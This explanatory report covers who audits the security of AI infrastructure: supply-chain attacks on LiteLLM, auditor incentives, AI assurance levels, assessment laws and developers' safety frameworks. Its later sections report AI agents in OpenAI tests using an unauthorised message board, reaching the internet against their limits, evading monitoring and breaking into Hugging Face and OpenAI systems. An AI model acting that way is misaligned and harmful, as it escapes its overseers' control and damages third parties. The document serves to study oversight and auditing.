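The insurer might well use LiteLLM, an AI gateway that gives developers one interface to more than 100 models. The company behind it is caught up in the Delve dispute. Its website described it as certified under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report of 26 March 2026 that Delve had handled the earlier certification work.

Two days before that report, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software. According to the company's own account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), they were available for about 40 minutes. The malware collected passwords and cloud keys. LiteLLM traced the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically in its release system and that attackers had compromised. Three of LiteLLM's own practices made the damage worse, including never changing its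 release passwords and not specifying which version of the scanner to use.

No published evidence shows that Delve's work contributed to this. A thorough auditor might or might not have noticed the unchanging passwords, and we can't tell from the timing alone whether LiteLLM's auditor was thorough.

LiteLLM then took most of the steps an adviser would recommend. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would seek both certifications again using Vanta, a competitor of Delve, with independent auditors to verify the results. The company also hired Veria Labs to audit its gateway and started a bug bounty, which according to LiteLLM (2026) brought in a report of a serious flaw in how the gateway checked keys. The new SOC 2 Type 2 report was ready by early September (LiteLLM, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*).

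On 21 October attackers compromised LiteLLM again, and this time its own release system built, signed and published a malicious version. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that this version was on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week. Within about four and a half hours of the theft, researchers at Wiz saw the attacker testing which stolen cloud keys gave access to AI models.

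According to LiteLLM's first explanation, which Help Net Security reported, the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release procedure and start the release, a second engineer's to approve it, and a third's to delete records of what had happened. LiteLLM later warned that parts of its early explanation were wrong or incomplete.

If they do, the case shows a limit of audits that exists even when auditors are honest. Many companies require a second employee to approve each software release. An auditor tests this control by sampling releases and checking that each has two names on it. The malicious release had two names on it, so it would have passed. The control can stop a careless or dishonest employee, but not someone who steals two employees' identities. Testing for that means trying to steal them, which is a penetration tester's job.

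The attacker also seems to have started from an internal copy of the gateway that LiteLLM had left open to the internet, the kind of mistake a weekly scan is good at catching. An auditor examining the past period would have caught it only if the machine was already exposed, in scope and in the sample. None of this proves that the September report was wrong, since the auditor gave an opinion on a period that had already ended. A single breach is also weak evidence about the quality of an audit, as is a year without one.

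### An experiment with auditors' pay

In 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published a field experiment on auditors' incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution. For some of the plants, the experimenters instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool, and had other people re-check some of the readings. These auditors reported more honestly than those chosen and paid by the plants.

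In the invented example above, random assignment and pooled payment remove the $50,000 cost of an honest report, because the client can no longer dismiss the auditor. If re-checks raise the chance of exposure from 1% to 5%, the average cost of a false report rises from $20,000 to $100,000. The experiment combined these changes, so it is much better evidence that they work together than that any one of them would work alone.

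Security auditors face almost exactly the same incentive, since their clients also choose, pay and dismiss them. But security is much harder to measure than pollution. A second inspector can repeat a reading of a chimney's dust emissions and compare it with the legal limit, whereas there is no comparable measurement of a GPU cluster's security. Two honest teams testing the same system find different flaws, as the insurer's staff and its outside testers did, so a re-checker who finds something new hasn't shown that the first auditor lied.

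Some of what auditors report can still be re-checked if the company keeps the records. There are definite answers to questions such as how many people had administrator accounts on 1 March, or whether the auditor really looked at the 25 cases listed in the report. Someone could re-check a sample of these facts and leave matters of judgement alone. This would catch invented evidence, which is the worst allegation against Delve.

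Random assignment would be harder because it requires many auditors of roughly equal competence, and few know GPU clusters. A cloud company could also reasonably object to opening its systems to a firm it didn't choose, particularly one that also works for a competitor. Pooled payment requires someone to collect the money. In Gujarat the auditors reported to a regulator, but companies usually get SOC 2 reports to satisfy customers, and no single customer can make them pay into a pool. An industry association or a few very large customers acting together could.

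### Levels of assurance for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auditing scheme for the developers of the most capable models. It covers information security, including theft of models and user data, as well as misuse, unintended model behaviour and wider social harms. Auditors would examine the whole company instead of one product, because a model that the company uses only internally can also cause harm.

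One of their complaints about present practice is that readers can't tell how deeply an assessor looked. They therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditor works from | What readers still take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides, about a particular system | Much of the company's account, and most of what lies outside that system | The peak of current practice; proposed as the baseline |
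| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a broader look at the company | Less of the company's account | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | That the company hasn't mounted a serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that would change the conclusions | Little apart from the auditor's own competence and honesty | Not yet feasible |

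Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want governments, charities and developers to pay for research and early trials. The difficulty is clear when an auditor checks whether model weights are protected from theft. At the lower levels, the auditor can examine the storage the company points to and ask who has access. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to know that no other copy exists on any machine the company owns or rents, and that the logs provided are genuine. A developer may have many thousands of processors spread over several sites and suppliers, and no one has a reliable way to check them all from outside while keeping the company's secrets safe.

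The same labels would be useful much lower down. A SOC 2 report on the insurer's cloud company has no comparable grade, so readers have to work out from the list of tests how much the auditor saw and how much the company merely claimed. The four levels were not written for GPU clouds, though, and a cloud company couldn't simply adopt them.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard contract terms so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor. Under their proposals, people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but don't settle on one in their main recommendations.

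They propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. This oversight corresponds to the re-check in Gujarat. It is probably the part of the plan that would do the most to keep auditors honest, if the new body inspected actual audits and not only auditors' paperwork.

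Their third proposal is meant to deal with findings that go out of date. Auditors would list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. They would do occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, return after a new release or a serious incident, and rely on automated monitoring for things that change daily. At the insurer's cloud company, for example, a finding that customers can't reach each other on the fast network might lapse whenever the company replaced the software controlling its switches. This is better than printing a date on the report's cover. It also answers the interviewee who dismissed ISO 27001 as a point-in-time standard, at least for settings that can be monitored automatically.

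The plan depends on the supply of auditors growing quickly, but it also requires deep expertise, strict independence and waiting periods between jobs, each of which shrinks the supply. The people who understand the security of large AI clusters have mostly worked for companies that run them. Accreditation can worsen the shortage if the entry requirements favour large firms with good paperwork over small ones with good testers.

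Letting findings lapse could also have serious drawbacks. Some developers change their systems weekly, so if the conditions for lapsing are too strict, they would have no valid findings most of the time, and customers would learn to ignore the lapses. If the company has a say in the conditions, it will want loose ones.

Deep access also puts the weights within reach of more people. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise material too sensitive to share, but a reader would then have to trust those systems.

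Auditors do make factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct them. But McCormack and colleagues' interviewees distrusted discussions between auditor and client before the official report. The two positions are compatible if the auditor keeps the first draft, the company's comments and a record of every change, and the accrediting body can read them.

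The 48 people named on the paper include staff of Apollo Research, which evaluates models, and UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. Both organizations could gain if auditing became normal. According to a note in the paper, being named on it doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

### Reading a report

For now, the reader of an audit report has to do more of the checking. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, lists questions to ask about a SOC 2 report and warns that a company that relies on a flawed one may end up liable. The questions include whether the report covers the services the customer depends on, when the testing took place, and what has changed since. The commentary also recommends suspicion when dozens of organisations all report no incidents, because a report without a single exception may come from an auditor who didn't test thoroughly.

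The insurer could do most of this in an afternoon. It would check that the scope includes its own region and service, and look for tests of the fast network, the clearing of processor memory and the remote-management controllers. It would check that the auditor exists, is licensed and has other clients of this kind, then read the exceptions and ask what the company did about them.

A customer can rely on an outside auditor's report most for routine matters that leave records, such as removing former employees' accounts, running background checks and practicing the incident plan each year. Auditors have long experience with these, and false statements about them are fairly easy to expose. The customer can rely on the report much less for isolation between customers, because the auditor may not have had the skill or the instructions to test it, and a fault may be noticeable only to another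 customer.

For those questions, the insurer can ask the cloud company for the summary of a penetration test that started from a customer's account, with the date and the name of the testers. It can also ask permission to open a second account and try to reach the first from there. If the company refuses both, the insurer should mark the requirement "other than satisfied" in its own assessment, even if the company's SOC 2 report is clean.

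## Which laws and standards say who must do the assessment?

So far the insurer has chosen who checks its systems, but often a law or a contract makes that choice. Some rules let an organisation assess itself, some allow the assessor to be an employee who doesn't run the system, and some require an outsider. Few of these rules were written with AI in mind, but many apply to AI infrastructure because they cover any machine that holds the data they protect.

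### Where an organisation may assess itself

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors that hold non-public government information. Level 1 is for basic contract information. Level 2 is for more sensitive material, such as technical drawings, and has 110 requirements. Ross and Pillitteri explain how to assess a later edition of these requirements. An AI cluster used to train a model on those drawings also falls under the scheme.

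The department planned to start with self-assessment and then require outside assessment. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), Phase 1 began in November 2025 with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have required outside certification at Level 2 for applicable contracts. In 2027, government assessors would have begun assessments at Level 3, which covers information that the most capable attackers want.

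On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that officials may now ask only for self-assessments, and that the 110 requirements still bind contractors who hold the sensitive material. The pause was still in place on 18 November, when small contractors testified in Congress. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that one of them, who runs a company of five people, was quoted just under $200,000 for Level 2. But the quote covered preparation and repairs as well as the assessor's fee, and a company that assessed itself honestly would still have to pay for much of that.

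Self-assessment has some legal force. The department still plans to have its own staff do some assessments, and a false score can be expensive. In November 2026, two related contractors agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included inaccurate assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

Customers can also require an outside assessment when the government doesn't. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which only 23.3% of the main contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors. Redspin, which ran the survey, carries out CMMC assessments and benefits from demand for them, and its respondents may take certification more seriously than most contractors do.

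The EU's AI Act also relies heavily on self-assessment. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and pricing life or health insurance. For most of them, the company that builds the system checks its own compliance, a procedure the Act calls internal control. A notified body, which is an outside organisation approved by a member state, must help assess some biometric systems and many products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. The builder of a biometric system can avoid this requirement by fully applying the official European technical standards, where they exist.

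The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including tampering with their training data, but it doesn't require an inspection of the whole data centre. The insurer's claims summaries are probably not high-risk, though a pricing model it built for health insurance would be. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

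### Where an independent employee may do it

Payment card companies require businesses that store, process or transmit card details to follow, by contract, a security standard called PCI DSS. Requirement 11.4 calls for penetration tests from outside and inside the network at least every 12 months and after any significant change. A qualified employee may do the tests if they are organisationally independent, meaning they don't work for the people who manage the systems under test.

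The same standard requires an approved outside vendor for the quarterly scan from the internet, but not for the harder penetration test. This is probably because a scan works much the same way for every client, so the card industry can test the vendors once and rely on them, while a good penetration test depends more on knowing the particular system.

PCI DSS also requires companies that host many customers on shared systems to support those customers' external penetration tests, either by providing evidence of their own testing or by giving the customers access. If the insurer kept card numbers on its rented cluster, it could ask the cloud company for either, but this requirement doesn't cover claims files.

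A 2024 regulation under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive may apply to GPU clouds. It requires cloud and data-centre companies to have their network and information security independently reviewed by people with audit skills. Employees may do the reviews if, as in internal audit, they are outside the line of authority of the staff they review. A company too small for that must find another way to keep the reviews impartial.

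The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. At least once a year, all but the smallest firms must test the computer systems that support their critical or important functions. The testers may be employees or outsiders, but they must be independent, and the firm must prevent conflicts of interest.

If the insurer were in the EU and paying claims counted as a critical function, this rule would require it to test the rented cluster. Its two security employees set up the accounts there, so it would be hard to call either independent. An internal auditor with the right skills or an outside firm could do the test.

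DORA also helps with the layers the insurer doesn't control. Contracts for critical functions must give the financial firm, or someone it appoints, the right to inspect and audit the supplier. The firm and supplier may agree on other forms of evidence if an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers. An EU insurer would find it difficult to use a supplier that refused all scrutiny, but the audit right doesn't include permission to attack the cloud company's network.

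### Where only an outsider will do

DORA has a stricter rule for large or important firms that their national authorities select. These firms must do threat-led penetration testing, a red-team exercise on live systems based on intelligence about real attackers, at least every three years unless the authority changes the interval.

Banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly as "significant" may use only outside testers. Other selected firms may use their own testers if the authority approves, after confirming that the firm has enough resources and no conflict of interest. They must still hire outsiders for every third test, or once every nine years at the standard pace. The threat intelligence must always come from an outside supplier, so even an in-house red team imitates attackers that someone else chose and described.

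FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud services sold to federal agencies, normally requires an outside assessor it recognises to examine a service before approval and again every year. The cloud company scans its own systems and reports the results monthly. In 2025 FedRAMP began piloting a redesign called 20x, which replaces much of the written description with evidence that software can collect and check.

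Defence contractors that put sensitive defence information in a cloud service must also make sure that the service meets the FedRAMP standard for moderate risk or an equivalent one. A Defense Department memorandum of December 2023 required an outside assessor to confirm any claim of equivalence. While CMMC's second phase is on hold, a contractor can score its own network, but the GPU cloud that stores its drawings may need an outside assessment.

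ISO 27001 certification requires both internal audits and audits by an outside certifier. The organisation must run the internal audits at planned intervals with objective and impartial auditors, and it may hire outsiders to do them. The scope it chooses determines how much of its infrastructure the audits cover. No general law requires a company to get certified.

### What AI rules demand of the largest developers

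Rules for developers of the most capable models mostly address catastrophic misuse and loss of control. They cover infrastructure mainly through provisions on protecting model weights.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, but doesn't specify who must check those protections. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which signatories can use to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to withstand. The chapter lists ways to confirm that their defences meet the goal, including red-teaming, bug bounties and, where internal expertise is insufficient, independent outside reviews.

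The same chapter is stricter about model behaviour. It requires qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. For security, the developer first decides whether its own staff know enough. A team that has never considered firmware attacks is likely to overrate its ability to test for them, so developers who most need an outside review may be the least likely to order one. Under DORA, by contrast, the authority decides whether a firm's own red team is good enough.

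Signatories also commit to making their board, or a similar body, responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the code lets the developer choose who provides that assurance. It could be an internal audit department or an outside firm.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), these developers must hire an independent third party every year from 1 January 2028 to audit their compliance with the Act and assess their internal controls. The auditor must explain every deviation.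 Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes the bill's test of auditor independence. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other apart from the audit fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

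The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* covers infrastructure security only in part. It requires each developer to describe how it secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" and to follow that description. The auditor checks whether it did. As with a SOC 2 report, a developer that describes modest protections can comply by providing them. Auditors must also have expertise in the safety of frontier models, but someone could have that expertise without ever having tested a network.

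TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection is partly valid for security, because nobody has agreed on a standard for AI data centres. But an auditor doesn't need a new standard to check whether only the listed employees can copy the weights, because that is a factual question.

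The penalties are small for companies of this size. They are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, or 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue at which a developer comes under the Act. Publication may worry developers more, because customers and journalists will read the reports. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before 2028, which would let a developer fix problems before it has to publish them.

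New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties of disclosure and incident reporting. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Commentators disagree about whether it requires an audit. WTOP News says a developer needs a single independent audit when it becomes large enough to qualify, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that neither New York nor California shares Illinois's audit requirement. Crowell & Moring is more likely to be right, because its lawyers were comparing the statutes for clients, and Levi and colleagues also treat the audit as unique to Illinois.

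California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but doesn't require an outside audit. Two other California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors, though neither was law by the end of that year. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given developers who volunteered for certification some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. Both bills covered AI systems in general, so an auditor on the register wouldn't necessarily know how to examine a computing cluster.

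On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Internal controls could cover the security of servers and weights, or only the procedures for releasing a model, so the accord's value for infrastructure security will depend on what the signatories ask their auditors to examine.

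### Advice without legal force

Two sets of guidelines fit the insurer's situation better than the AI laws do. The 2024 advice by the NSA and its partners covers organisations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, but not those that only use an AI system another company runs. An insurer that downloaded its model and runs it on rented machines roughly fits this description.

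The agencies recommend outside audits and penetration tests before a system goes live, but don't say how often to repeat them. When an organisation replaces the model with a new version, they advise a full evaluation, including security tests, before the system goes back into use. They don't specify who should do this evaluation. In-house staff would be the practical choice for an organisation that changes models every month or two.

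The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has guidelines that call for organisations using AI services to have independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes (*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, 2026). They may conduct the assessments themselves or commission them, as long as the people who manage the AI systems don't influence the assessments.

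Under the guidelines, auditors must confirm that a customer doesn't rely only on its provider's audits. They must also check the customer's own settings and how it divides responsibilities with the provider. At the insurer, that check could catch the forgotten chat interface, which would not appear in any report on the cloud company.

### Why several rules call for both

ISO 27001, FedRAMP and the Illinois Act all combine outside assessment with checks or controls inside the organisation, partly because outsiders work from samples. If the insurer makes 400 changes to its systems in a year, four of them dangerous, and an outside auditor examines 25 at random, the chance that the sample includes a dangerous change is about 23%. In-house staff, who are there all year, have to review the other 375.

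The auditor's sample is much better at showing whether that review takes place. If employees skipped it for 30% of the changes, the chance that all 25 sampled changes had a review is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,000. An outside auditor is therefore much more likely to discover that employees have stopped checking for mistakes than to find a rare mistake. Auditors have this role under the Illinois Act, which has them assess a developer's internal controls.

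Another reason to make a company assess itself and sign the result is that prosecutors can then hold it responsible for what it signed, as the defence settlements show. If the only assessment came from outside, the company could more easily blame the assessor for whatever went wrong.

Rule-makers also have to allow for a shortage of outside assessors. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that defence suppliers complained about long waits for outside audits as well as the cost. The Pentagon had expected tens of thousands of contractors to need one. If 100 assessment firms each completed 50 audits a year, auditing 50,000 contractors would take ten years. DORA and the AI Act avoid this problem by requiring outside assessors only where a failure would do the most harm or where outside approval already exists.

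Requiring both in-house and outside assessments adds costs, particularly for small firms, which may pay people to prepare for an inspection instead of fixing security problems. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, wants CMMC to be more dynamic and to depend less on point-in-time assessments. There is little published evidence that organisations required to do both suffer fewer breaches than similar ones required to do only one.

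General security rules matter more to the insurer than AI rules do. If it were in the EU, took card payments and wanted an ISO certificate, it would need an outside firm for the quarterly card-system scans and the certification audit. An independent employee could do the yearly penetration tests and the internal audits. No AI law would require anyone to test its cluster unless it started using AI for something on the high-risk list.

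The table lists the rules as they stood in November 2026.

| Rule | Who is bound | Who may assess | How often | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC Levels 1 and 2 | US defence contractors | The contractor itself, during the pause | Level 1 yearly; Level 2 every three years, with a yearly statement | Self-assessment yes; outside certification suspended |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that build them | Mostly the builder; a notified body for some biometrics and regulated products | Before first use or sale, and after substantial changes | From December 2027 and August 2028 |
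| PCI DSS 11.4 | Businesses that handle card details | Qualified employee or outsider, independent of the system's managers | Yearly, and after significant changes | Yes, by contract |
| NIS2 regulation | Cloud, data-centre and some other digital companies in the EU | Competent reviewers outside the line of authority, including employees | At planned intervals, and after major changes or incidents | Yes |
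| DORA, general testing | EU financial firms, except the smallest | Independent employees or outsiders | Yearly for critical systems | Yes |
| DORA, threat-led testing | Firms that authorities select | Outsiders for significant banks; others may use approved employees, with outsiders every third test | Normally at least every three years | Yes |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services sold to US agencies | Recognised outside assessor | Before approval, then yearly | Yes; redesign under way |
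| ISO 27001 | Organisations that seek a certificate | Impartial internal auditors and an outside certifier | Internal audits as planned; certifier at least yearly | Yes, voluntary |
| EU code of practice, security chapter | Developers that sign | The developer's staff; outsiders where internal expertise is insufficient | Regularly, with no single fixed interval | Yes, voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Largest AI developers | Independent outsider | Yearly | Audits from January 2028 |
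| New York RAISE Act | Largest AI developers | Probably no compulsory outside auditor | Not applicable | From January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developers that volunteer; AI auditors | Approved private bodies; registered auditors | Not fixed as a general duty | Bills from 2025, not law by the end of that year |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Company controls and an external auditor | No enforceable schedule | Signed, not legally binding |
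| Advice by the NSA and partners | Nobody; for organisations that run AI systems others developed | Outside experts | Before deployment | Advice only |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Nobody; for users of AI services | Employees or outsiders, independent of those who manage the AI | At least yearly | Advice only |

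## How do the developers of the most capable models divide the work?

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, the companies that develop the most capable models mostly decide for themselves who checks their security. Their choice is harder than the insurer's, because a foreign government might spend years trying to steal their models' weights. Few outsiders know how to test a large training cluster, and each outsider given access is another person a spy could target.

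### Which attackers the companies plan for

In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers a company could withstand. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professional hackers who spend a few weeks and up to about $10,000 on a target. Level 3 protects against criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, and level 4 against the routine operations of leading state hacking groups. Level 5 protects against those states' highest-priority operations, for which RAND imagined as many as 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND thought no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national-security agencies.

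An ordinary outside test can provide little evidence about security at the upper levels. Two testers who spend ten days on a cluster put in roughly the effort of a level 2 attacker. If they fail to reach the weights, the company learns something about its security at level 2 but almost nothing about level 4. A longer test by more skilled people would show more, but most people who know how state hackers work are in government.

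Later work, including the EU's code of practice, has kept RAND's idea of starting from the attacker. Governments have also begun to do some of the testing themselves. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2025 a government team tested the security of an OpenAI product and reported two flaws. But that product was open to customers, so the test provides little evidence about the security of the clusters that hold unreleased weights.

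### What the companies promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates for services they sell to businesses. Those audits don't have to cover the research clusters where staff train new models. OpenAI and Google also pay bug bounties, but bounty hunters can normally test only what they can reach from outside.

Developers make most of their promises about weights in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

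Amazon scored highest on security measures, with 74%, mainly because it described its defences over nearly three pages, including its encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%. Elon Musk's company xAI scored zero because it wrote only that it had implemented appropriate standards. The scores measure how much a company has written about its defences, so a company with excellent defences that disclosed nothing would also score zero. Some secrecy about defences is reasonable.

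Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outsiders to confirm that their security was sufficient, and each scored 25% for it. Anthropic mentioned planned independent audits but did not require them. OpenAI required "independent security audits" for models at the High capability level but gave no detail for the next level, Critical. That gap became important in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI may have added the detail since the scoring.

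The table shows the scores for audit at eight of the 12 companies.

| Company | Internal audit | Outside audit or review | What the company committed to from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 25% | 90% | Yearly audits of whether it follows its framework |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | Roughly yearly reviews of procedure only |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | Validation of security controls and stress tests of safeguards |
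| Cohere | 0% | 25% | Penetration tests and red-teaming |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | No concrete audit |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which probably makes them look worse than they are. A company as large as Amazon or Meta has internal auditors, so its zero means only that its AI framework gives them no role, and they may still audit its servers. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not match practice. They also took their ideal from an earlier paper by SaferAI, where they work, and other experts might have weighted the criteria differently.

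The ranking is also a poor guide to who tests infrastructure. Cohere came last overall, yet it is one of the few companies to promise outside penetration tests. Anthropic's reviewers check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they could confirm that the company held every required security review without judging whether anyone could steal the model weights.

Some developers weakened their promises in later versions of their policies. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version it wrote only that it "may" show qualified outside testers unredacted versions of its publications, and it changed "would" to "may" in many other places. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes like these. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally in version 3 of its policy, it published long explanations,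 so outsiders could at least argue with its reasons.

None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. This became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI needed outsiders to investigate its models.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in through its own monitoring, in which a language model helps sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company traced the intruder's actions itself, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the case to law enforcement. At that point, the company didn't know whose agents had broken in.

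OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a longer account published five weeks later, reports that in late May an internal team had already seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. When another problem led OpenAI to open a security incident on 5 July, the leaders handling it didn't understand the significance of those observations. Their team repaired the damage, and the tests resumed.

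OpenAI's employees had therefore seen the warning signs, but the information hadn't reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI also had software that monitored many of its training runs for misbehaviour, but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the version it was using by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI had by then improved the software with this incident in mind.

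The security company CrowdStrike then helped OpenAI check its understanding of what the models had done inside OpenAI's network and elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with people losing control of AI systems, to examine why the agents had behaved as they did.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of METR's work at OpenAI. Three people spent six days there instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they asked questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They had seven questions to answer about a period OpenAI chose, 26 June to 13 July. The terms excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, earlier incidents during training, and OpenAI's plans for repairs. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free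 computing credits.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though it had agreed beforehand to let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work. It used its right to redact to limit direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30. The investigators wrote that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The admission is to their credit, but it shows that fear of losing access can influence even an assessor who takes no fee.

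As a result, the public has an outside account of what the agents did on their message board but not of how OpenAI's security failed. Readers depend on OpenAI for that, including its description of CrowdStrike's role. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, claiming that the incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The investigators couldn't have tested that claim, because most of those incidents would have been outside their scope.

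Both companies then changed their security. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its passwords and keys, and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. The intruder had moved through those clusters over a weekend, and the company also arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI separated risky work more strictly from the internet and from other internal networks, restricted access to weights, and began using its own models to attack its isolation barriers continuously. Its new rules specify who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Nearly all of these changes are to what OpenAI's own staff and software do.

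### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a different kind of outside check, in which assessors work inside the company for a long period with about as much access as an employee. People in the industry call these assessors embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table shows what each assessor examines.

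| Assessor | Developer | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training data, monitoring records, approved staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Samples of saved models, of their activity and of monitoring records from that run |
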